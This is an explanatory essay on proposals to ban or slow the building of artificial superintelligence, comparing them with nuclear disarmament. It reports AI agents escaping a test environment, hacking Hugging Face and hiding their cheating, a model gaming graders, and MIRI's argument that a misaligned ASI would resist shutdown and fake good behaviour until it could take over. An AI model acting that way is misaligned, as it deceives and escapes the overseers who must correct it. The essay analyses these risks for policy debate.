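# Should humanity refuse to build artificial superintelligence? The arguments and the comparison with nuclear disarmament

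## What does it mean to abstain from building superintelligence, and why is it compared with nuclear disarmament?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would be substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, such as proving theorems, running a company and writing the next generation of AI software. Several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it, and some scientists and politicians want nobody to do so. Abstention means that everyone able to build ASI decides not to, either for now or for good.

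Abstaining is difficult largely because everyone would have to do it. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, that mainly changes who builds superintelligence first. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They guessed that a pact between the two countries would last a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt, but even they would leave today's AI systems in use, so abstaining from ASI does not mean giving up AI.

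The main reason for refusing to build ASI is doubt about alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend. A misaligned ASI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Advocates want to build ASI mainly because an aligned one could cure diseases, end scarcity and make discoveries that would otherwise take centuries, according to a November 2026 summary of their views by the progressive news site Common Dreams.

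Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at roughly human level across cognitive tasks, a lower threshold than superintelligence. Most people in the field expect AGI to come first, and superintelligence could follow soon after. An AGI can by definition do the work of an AI researcher, so thousands of copies might design better systems, which would then design still better ones. This process is called recursive self-improvement. For this reason, a ban on superintelligence may have to cover much less capable systems, and Scher and colleagues would halt development before anyone has an AGI that can automate AI research.

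The word "superintelligence" now has several meanings. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order requiring US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026), the new term takes over the existing legal definition of AI for the time being, so it covers ordinary chatbots. The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* contrasted this with the common industry meaning of systems more capable than humans at every imaginable skill. The argument over abstention concerns the industry's meaning. Some critics use a stronger definition. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded an advocacy group, defines superintelligence as vastly superhuman and therefore very hard or impossible to control, as reported in Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt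 'Super Intelligence'*. The two sides dispute whether superintelligence could be controlled, so it is better to leave control out of the definition and argue about it separately.

### How developers train a frontier model, and why regulators count the arithmetic

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its core is a neural network, an enormous chain of multiplications and additions whose output depends on hundreds of billions, sometimes trillions, of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. During training, the network receives a passage of text and guesses the next token, or fragment of text. A program compares the guess with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages use other measures, such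 as whether people preferred an answer or whether a piece of code passed its tests, but they still make small automatic corrections to the weights.

Engineers don't write down a model's goals. Scher and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes find features among the weights that are associated with particular inputs or outputs, but nobody can manually give the model a chosen set of preferences. This is a large part of why alignment remains an open problem.

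Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in the whole training process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The main stage takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, by a common rule of thumb. A network with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if every weight takes part in every step. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.

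Limits on training compute are meant to limit capability, which nobody can predict from a model's design before training. Compute can be estimated in advance, and it leaves physical traces because frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and use a great deal of electricity. The known weakness of this measure is that algorithms improve, so the same 10²⁴ operations produce a more capable model each year. A fixed ceiling therefore becomes looser over time unless someone keeps lowering it or also restricts research on algorithms.

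### Never, not yet, more slowly, or no special limit

A moratorium ends on a stated date or when a stated condition is met, while a permanent ban has no provision for lifting it. Both kinds of moratorium have had prominent backers. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Statement on Superintelligence of late 2025 calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that ASI can be built safely and strong public support. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI work until federal safety rules exist.

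Deliberate slowing is a different proposal, because developers would still build ASI, but later and with more time to prepare. OpenAI's leaders sketched one version in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which the leading developers could agree, backed by a new international organisation, to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year. The idea has since returned. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, by early December 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published a second essay under the title "We Must Pace the Frontier", and OpenAI had proposed tracking the pace of progress by the perplexity of its basic models, a measure of how badly they predict text.

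The position furthest from abstention is to have no special limits at all. Trump has argued that the industry must stay unregulated so that the United States keeps its lead over China, according to the Free Press Journal. Positions in between include licensing, a joint international project, and early access for those who defend against attacks. These are ways to build ASI or to cope with attempts to build it, so someone can favour strict versions of all of them without favouring abstention.

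The claim that humanity should never build artificial superintelligence (ASI) is different from the claim that it should not build one yet, and evidence for one can be useless for the other. If today's training methods were certain to produce a misaligned ASI, that would be an excellent reason not to build one today, but it would have no bearing on whether to build one a century from now, when the methods may be different. Anyone who wants a permanent ban has to show either that even an aligned ASI would be bad for us or that no amount of evidence could ever make the risk acceptable.

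One argument against building artificial superintelligence (ASI) concerns what people have begun to call handover, the passing of society's decisions from humans to AI. In the blog post AI #197, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the pressure to hand over would be very strong once an ASI existed, whether or not it was aligned, and that the known alternatives all look worse in one way or another. He concludes that it makes little sense to keep trying to build a superintelligence without a good plan for an aligned one, though somebody might still come up with such a plan.

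Anyone arguing for "not yet" must show that the danger now outweighs the harm of delay, and that delay would achieve something, for instance that alignment research would progress while frontier development was paused. A moratorium also needs a condition for lifting it and somebody able to judge whether the world has met that condition. If nobody could ever verify the condition, the moratorium would in effect be a permanent ban. The length of the moratorium matters too, since Scher and colleagues speak of a halt of potentially decades, which for many people now alive means the rest of their lives.

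Even the most famous demand to stop does not rule out building superintelligence later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Scher and colleagues work, wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that the world should "shut it all down". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. But he also wrote that humans could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given "precision and preparation and new scientific insights". He guessed that making it safe would take at least half as long as the sixty-odd years AI research had taken to get to GPT-4.

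### Where AI stands in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after several independent checking programs had passed it. Alpöge worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is hard to tell from outside how much credit each deserves, but a model that can take a leading mathematician to the end of this proof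 is past ordinary expert level in at least one field.

On 2 December 2026, three US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI developers had reported findings that affect the security of some current encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies said the findings posed no immediate and widespread threat, but on the same day the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption.

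None of this amounts to ASI, which has to be better than humans at essentially everything. The abilities of OpenAI's newest large model, GPT-6.2 Astra, are still uneven. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said at its release in November that it surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agreed that it solves extremely hard problems but complained that it struggles to work out what the user wanted and chases whatever an automatic grader will reward.

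Forecasts about superintelligence differ widely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 1 December that AI progress had accelerated this year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). He was speaking on stage with a business partner and has a commercial interest in the technology. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence "is arriving". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that there is no risk of it and that the danger is the people who control the software, Common Dreams reported. The Riemann proof makes it harder to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but it does not refute her, because success is much easier to test in mathematics than in most of life.

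### How nuclear weapons came into the argument

Nuclear disarmament is the reduction of nuclear arsenals, possibly to zero, and nuclear abolition is the elimination of all nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation means preventing more states from acquiring them. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Two other terms, verification and latency, apply to AI as much as to nuclear weapons. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Latency is the ability to build or rebuild a prohibited technology quickly because the knowledge and equipment remain.

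The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons predates 2023, but it entered mainstream politics that spring, partly through Yudkowsky's article in TIME. He asked governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He wrote that the countries behind a moratorium should be ready to bomb a large AI data centre built by a country outside it, even at some risk of nuclear war. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later he explained that he had meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. His precedent was Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. His proposal accepts a risk of nuclear war to enforce the moratorium, which makes it very different from nuclear disarmament.

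In an OpenAI post of 22 May 2023, Altman and two co-authors wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. The new agency would inspect and audit any AI project above a certain level of capability or compute, and could restrict how developers deploy the results.

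Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among its signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said people now needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists had before anyone built the atomic bomb.

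The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, took up both ideas within two weeks. According to ThePrint, he told reporters that the world must take seriously the scientists who put the AI threat on a par with nuclear war, and said he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA. IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development* records that he later also mentioned other models to the Council, including the bodies for civil aviation and climate science.

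The one-sentence statement ranks a danger but proposes no policy, and the company heads who signed it kept building AI. The IAEA inspects reactors that keep running, so an agency modeled on it would supervise the development of ASI but would not necessarily prevent it. Neither the statement nor such an agency would commit anyone to abstaining. A better parallel for abstention is nuclear disarmament, or more precisely abolition, in which the states that have the world's most powerful weapon agree that no one may have it.

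Even that parallel is a little off, because abolitionists want governments to dismantle arsenals they already own and know how to use, while abstainers want companies and governments to forgo a machine that nobody owns and that might not obey its owner. Hendrycks's comparison with the years before the bomb is closer in that respect, but it is awkward for his side because the scientists had their conversations and the bomb was built anyway.

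Still, the nuclear record is the longest test of whether rival powers can hold back from a technology that could destroy them, and it bears on two separate questions. The first is whether restraint is possible, meaning that the parties could agree to it, check it and keep it up for decades. The second is whether it is wise, given what the world would lose and what other dangers might follow. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders answered no to both. They expected superintelligence to make the world much better, and they thought that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. Yudkowsky was certain that restraint was wise but did not expect it to happen.

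## What do the current proposals for a ban say?

By September 2026, lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom had proposed bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Both bills came after the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The Statement would lift its prohibition only once most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and only if the project also has "strong public buy-in". It is a non-binding petition, and it doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree or how much public support is enough.

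The US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would have the force of law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, after a summer in which several companies' models had broken out of their test environments. They present the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, cites earlier statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that each would stop or pause if its technology got ahead of its safeguards.

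The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. Dario Amodei published the main rival plan on 30 November, an outline for a law that would slow AI development without stopping it.

| | Statement on Superintelligence | US bill: the ban | US bill: the pause | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Developing superintelligence | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Developing the most advanced AI | Nothing by default, but government could block a particular model |
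| Where the line is | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or that could disempower humanity | "Advanced AI" | New frontier models, with limits that depend on their safeguards |
| How long it lasts | Until both conditions hold | Permanently | Until federal rules exist | At first 60 to 90 days for each new model's use in AI research |
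| What lifts it | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Only a new law | A working federal department with safety rules and a review process | The end of the wait, or better safeguards |
| Whom it binds | Nobody | Any person or entity under US law | Any person or entity under US law | Frontier AI companies under US law |
| Penalty | None | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies | The same | A blocked model; companies stay liable for harm |

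The prison term is deliberately close to the US penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For companies, the bill includes what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

The proposed ban is permanent, though Congress could repeal it like any other statute. The sponsors have attached no condition for lifting it, whatever scientists may learn about alignment, which is hard to reconcile with their reasons for wanting it. Sanders wants to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar also warns of AI too powerful to control. If control is the problem, their argument supports a moratorium until people learn to control superintelligence. Some of the bill's supporters inside the industry also sound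 as if they favor a moratorium. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong.

The pause, by contrast, could end without any progress on alignment, because it lasts only until the new department is running and has written its rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would still have to submit their plans to the department before development and get final approval before public deployment. The Statement therefore sets the most demanding test for going ahead, but it has no legal force.

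Sanders had already proposed a cruder moratorium in March 2026. His bill, printed by the U.S. Senate (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. It targets the buildings rather than the models, so developers could presumably keep training models in their existing data centres. Many of its demands have little to do with superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) includes requirements that new data centres use union labour, receive no taxpayer subsidies and not raise people's electricity bills.

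### Which systems would the US bill catch?

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described the banned systems in two ways. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gave a narrower description, AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The Associated Press, which received the bill before anyone else, also wrote "exceeds".

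Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government, even if it is not generally intelligent.

| System | "Match or exceed" (3 September) | "Exceeds" (23 September) |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman chess program | No | No |
| A model like GPT-6.2 Astra, brilliant in places and weak in others | Arguably | Probably not |
| AGI at roughly human level in every cognitive task | Yes | No |
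| A specialised hacking system that could bring down the government | Yes | Yes |
| A superintelligence whose developer has suppressed some abilities but could easily restore them | Yes | Unclear |
| ASI in the usual sense | Yes | Yes |

The most important difference is over AGI, because a ban that begins only above human level could take effect too late. The earlier wording avoids this problem, but it might outlaw products already on the market, depending on which humans the AI is compared with. Today's best chatbots arguably match an average adult across a broad range of written tasks, but match the leading expert in each field far less often. Neither definition specifies the comparison, so a court would have to choose one.

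"Most domains" is equally vague. Noam Brown claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in *some* domains. Whether those make up most domains depends on how one counts, since mathematics could be one domain or fifty, and a company's lawyers would count in whatever way kept its model legal. The Statement's definition leaves less room for this because it requires AI to outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but a ban with that wording would take effect very late.

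Nobody can test directly whether an AI system could disempower humanity, so regulators would have to infer the answer from component skills such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning. Reasonable experts would disagree about how those skills combine.

A further provision may matter more in practice than either definition. According to Roll Call, Casar pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. He has also said that the bill would halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. The provision would probably cover an AGI that only matches humans but can automate AI research, which would narrow the gap left by the word "exceeds".

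Some existing models might also fall under the ban. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide their cheating and coordination, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If that counts as an ability to deceive humans, OpenAI already had a system that the ban would prohibit. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might resolve such cases. But developers can't simply delete a skill from a neural network, and they would need some way to show that it was gone.

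Definitions based on capability also have the problem that a company could discover only after training a model that it had committed a crime. With a threshold in training compute, the company would know beforehand. Another bill, S. 2938 of 2025, uses such a threshold, though its purpose is testing. According to Congress Docket, the bill defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, a model with a trillion weights would cross that line after about 17 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-R1 used about a twenty-fifth of the bill's threshold, and the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement is a hundredth of it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, subject to congressional approval, so Congress could update the bill's definition as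 algorithms improve.

S. 2938 would fine companies at least $1 million a day for failing to comply, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. For a company worth a trillion dollars, a year of minimum fines would be less than 0.04 per cent of its value.

Sanders and Casar's temporary pause could also use a compute threshold. Neither their summary nor their September release includes one, and Casar has said only that the pause would not cover all AI systems. The threshold would determine whether the pause affected a handful of companies or much of the industry.

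### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Apart from his worry about authoritarian states, his reasons are that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology and how societies govern it, so he rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

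His outline for a law has five parts. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the first three. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.

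The fourth part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. An authorised body could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. The fifth part would let the authorities block training or deployment when a model passed certain capability limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

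Both Amodei's outline and the bill would let the government stop a training run. They differ on what happens when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. The bill would pause development until regulators have rules in place, and later models would need approval before deployment. Amodei's outline would let a company that has done its assessments and passed its tests continue unless someone finds an unacceptable risk.

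Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think the outline fails here. Their argument, which appears in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, is that scientists do not know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so judging models one at a time could give companies a stamp of approval to continue dangerously. The objection is serious, but it also applies to the Sanders–Casar bill once the pause ends and the new department starts approving models, so it supports a long moratorium more than it supports either plan.

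Amodei's waiting period has attracted the most ridicule, partly because Anthropic has adopted a much shorter one for itself. The company will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve later ones. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the slower speed to 85 km/h after reading about the 14-day wait.

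Gould and Bostock (2026) quantify the complaint in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They added a waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI research might accelerate. In the modified model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model while the new one waits, and the previous one is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

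The result depends on one forecasting model, and nobody knows how fast AI research will speed up. It also leaves out most of Amodei's plan, including an authorised body that could lengthen the wait and the fifth part of the outline, which could stop a model altogether. Still, the 60-to-90-day wait is the most concrete restriction he offers, and it seems unlikely to provide the time he says he wants.

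Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, though no law required it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei says that self-regulation cannot be a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

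That is also the weakness of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed it and wrote that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Yet even willing companies find such promises awkward to keep. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that companies have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

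Others doubt that Anthropic wants the law its chief executive describes. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that in October the company showed lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI said this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it did none of the sensible things in the essay. He added that the company could easily prove him wrong by backing a strong bill.

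Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. This is the right question about abstention, which by definition includes everyone. If Amodei's answer is yes, he disagrees with the abstainers only about whether such a pause could be arranged. If it is no, he must think that the benefits of AI, and his confidence that companies can build it safely, justify going ahead even when nobody else would. He has given little argument for that confidence.

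### The US bill after the elections

Sanders and Casar said in September that the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if they won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats won both the House and the Senate and take control in January 2027. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends that month, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar was still promoting it on 30 November, when he replied to Amodei's essay that "Laws are better" than blog posts.

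A spokesperson for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has said that Senate Democrats will make AI a top priority, but that does not mean they will vote for a ban. Even some safety campaigners have withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach".

The elections are also weak evidence of the public buy-in that the Statement calls for. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Newsweek that voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". But people can be unhappy about AI because of jobs, electricity bills or chatbots without having a view on whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

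Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so the bill would need many Republican votes.

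## Why do some people conclude that nobody should build it?

Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence mainly because they think humans could not control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue this in full in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* makes much the same case.

1. Training does not let developers choose an AI system's goals, so the first ASI would probably have goals that nobody intended.
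2. An ASI with the wrong goals could prevent people from correcting it or switching it off, and doing so would serve almost any goal it had.
3. The failure would be irreversible, so developers could not learn from it and try again.
4. Competition between companies and between countries leaves too little time to solve the problem first.

If all of this is true, whoever builds an ASI soon will probably kill everyone, themselves included. MIRI concludes that nobody should build one, at least until there is a scientific consensus that humanity would survive it.

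The claim about goals starts from the fact that training rewards behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different goals. A model that passes an ethics test may have good values or may just be good at ethics tests. MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures that like sugar and fat. Those tastes were a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make junk food. MIRI expects an AI system to develop similar stand-ins for the intended goal, which would match it during training but diverge from it later. The argument also requires these goals to be so far from the intended one that people would not survive an ASI pursuing them. Imprecise training alone doesn't establish this, since parents don't choose their children's goals either, and very few children grow up to be murderers.

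MIRI explains why an ASI would resist correction by comparing it to the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about its opponent but captures pieces because that helps it win. Similarly, nearly any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, and a system that is switched off achieves nothing. This is called instrumental convergence. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* points out that the argument requires catastrophic convergence, not just some convergence, since a system might gather resources for its task and still stop when told to.

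An ASI would also have to be able to defeat humanity. MIRI imagines, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than humans, which comes to about two hundred years of thinking a week, though physical work is slower. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, said that an attempt to make a deadly virus would more likely fail than succeed. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thought a much smarter system could trick people into helping. Xing's objection is stronger against any particular extinction scenario than against the general claim, since an ASI could try many things, but it is still a good reason not to be certain.

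Engineers normally make new machines safe by learning from the failures of early versions. MIRI argues that this won't work for ASI, because a misaligned system that understood its situation would behave well until it had a real chance to take over, so earlier tests would not reveal the danger. The argument assumes a fairly sharp break between systems that cannot take over and systems that can. If AI systems made clumsy, recoverable attempts to take power years before they could succeed, developers would have failures to learn from.

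MIRI thinks that alignment could easily take multiple generations of researchers, but forecasters expect ASI much sooner. *TasteVal* (2026) measured how well AI models judge which experiments are worth running, and the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored above the human experts. Putting this result into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model moved its median date for ASI from mid-2030 to late 2028, though the paper calls this substitution naive. Researchers in the wider field expect a longer wait. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed them since 2016, found a median date of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098, so the forecasts depend heavily on wording. The shortage of time is the only part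 of the argument that an international agreement could change directly. A moratorium could give researchers longer to learn how to choose an ASI's goals, though it would not make the task itself any easier.

### Near-certainty, or one chance in ten

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If all four steps of the argument have to hold, each must be about 97 per cent likely, given the ones before it, to reach 90 per cent overall. Someone who gave each step 80 per cent would put the chance of extinction at about 41 per cent, and someone who gave each step 56 per cent would put it at about 10 per cent.

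These calculations leave out other routes to disaster, and people rarely form their views by multiplying probabilities. Still, someone who seriously doubts any one step can't be nearly certain of disaster, while someone who moderately doubts all of them can still put the risk at one in ten.

Scher and colleagues rest their case for a treaty on the weaker version. They believe developers are not on track to solve alignment, but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. This is the better argument for abstention, because a government could accept it without settling how AI minds work. The government would still have to judge that the risk is near 10 per cent, and that this is too high to accept in return for what ASI might bring.

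### What researchers think the chance is

Three recent surveys asked AI researchers about very large risks. AI Impacts published the biggest in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. The expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* answered in May and June 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes the newest, a small poll by the news site Cybernews.

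| | AI Impacts | Forecasting Research Institute | Cybernews |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people answered | December 2024 | May–June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Who answered | 1,489 researchers, across three versions of the question | A panel of AI experts | 103 researchers |
| What they had to judge | The chance that future AI advances cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power | The chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | How plausible it is that self-improving AI will pose a major risk to humanity within five years |
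| What they answered | Median 10%, mean 18% | Median by 2100: 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, 2% if it is slow | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat, 8% not at all |

The AI Impacts question covered more than human extinction, though people often quote the 10 per cent figure as the chance that everyone dies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records the 2023 wording as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects people to live comfortably under AI rule could therefore give a high answer. The median answer was 5 per cent in 2023, so it doubled in about a year.

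Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks that employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. The choice of respondents can greatly affect the result. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the average answer was 50.5 per cent.

The answers also vary widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. There is indeed no expert consensus to defer to, but the disagreement should not reassure anyone deciding whether to build an ASI, since 51 per cent of respondents put the danger at 10 per cent or higher.

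The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates are the most useful for a debate about slowing down, because the same experts considered scenarios of both rapid and slow AI progress. They thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, so the choice between the two is close to the choice between building ASI soon and holding back.

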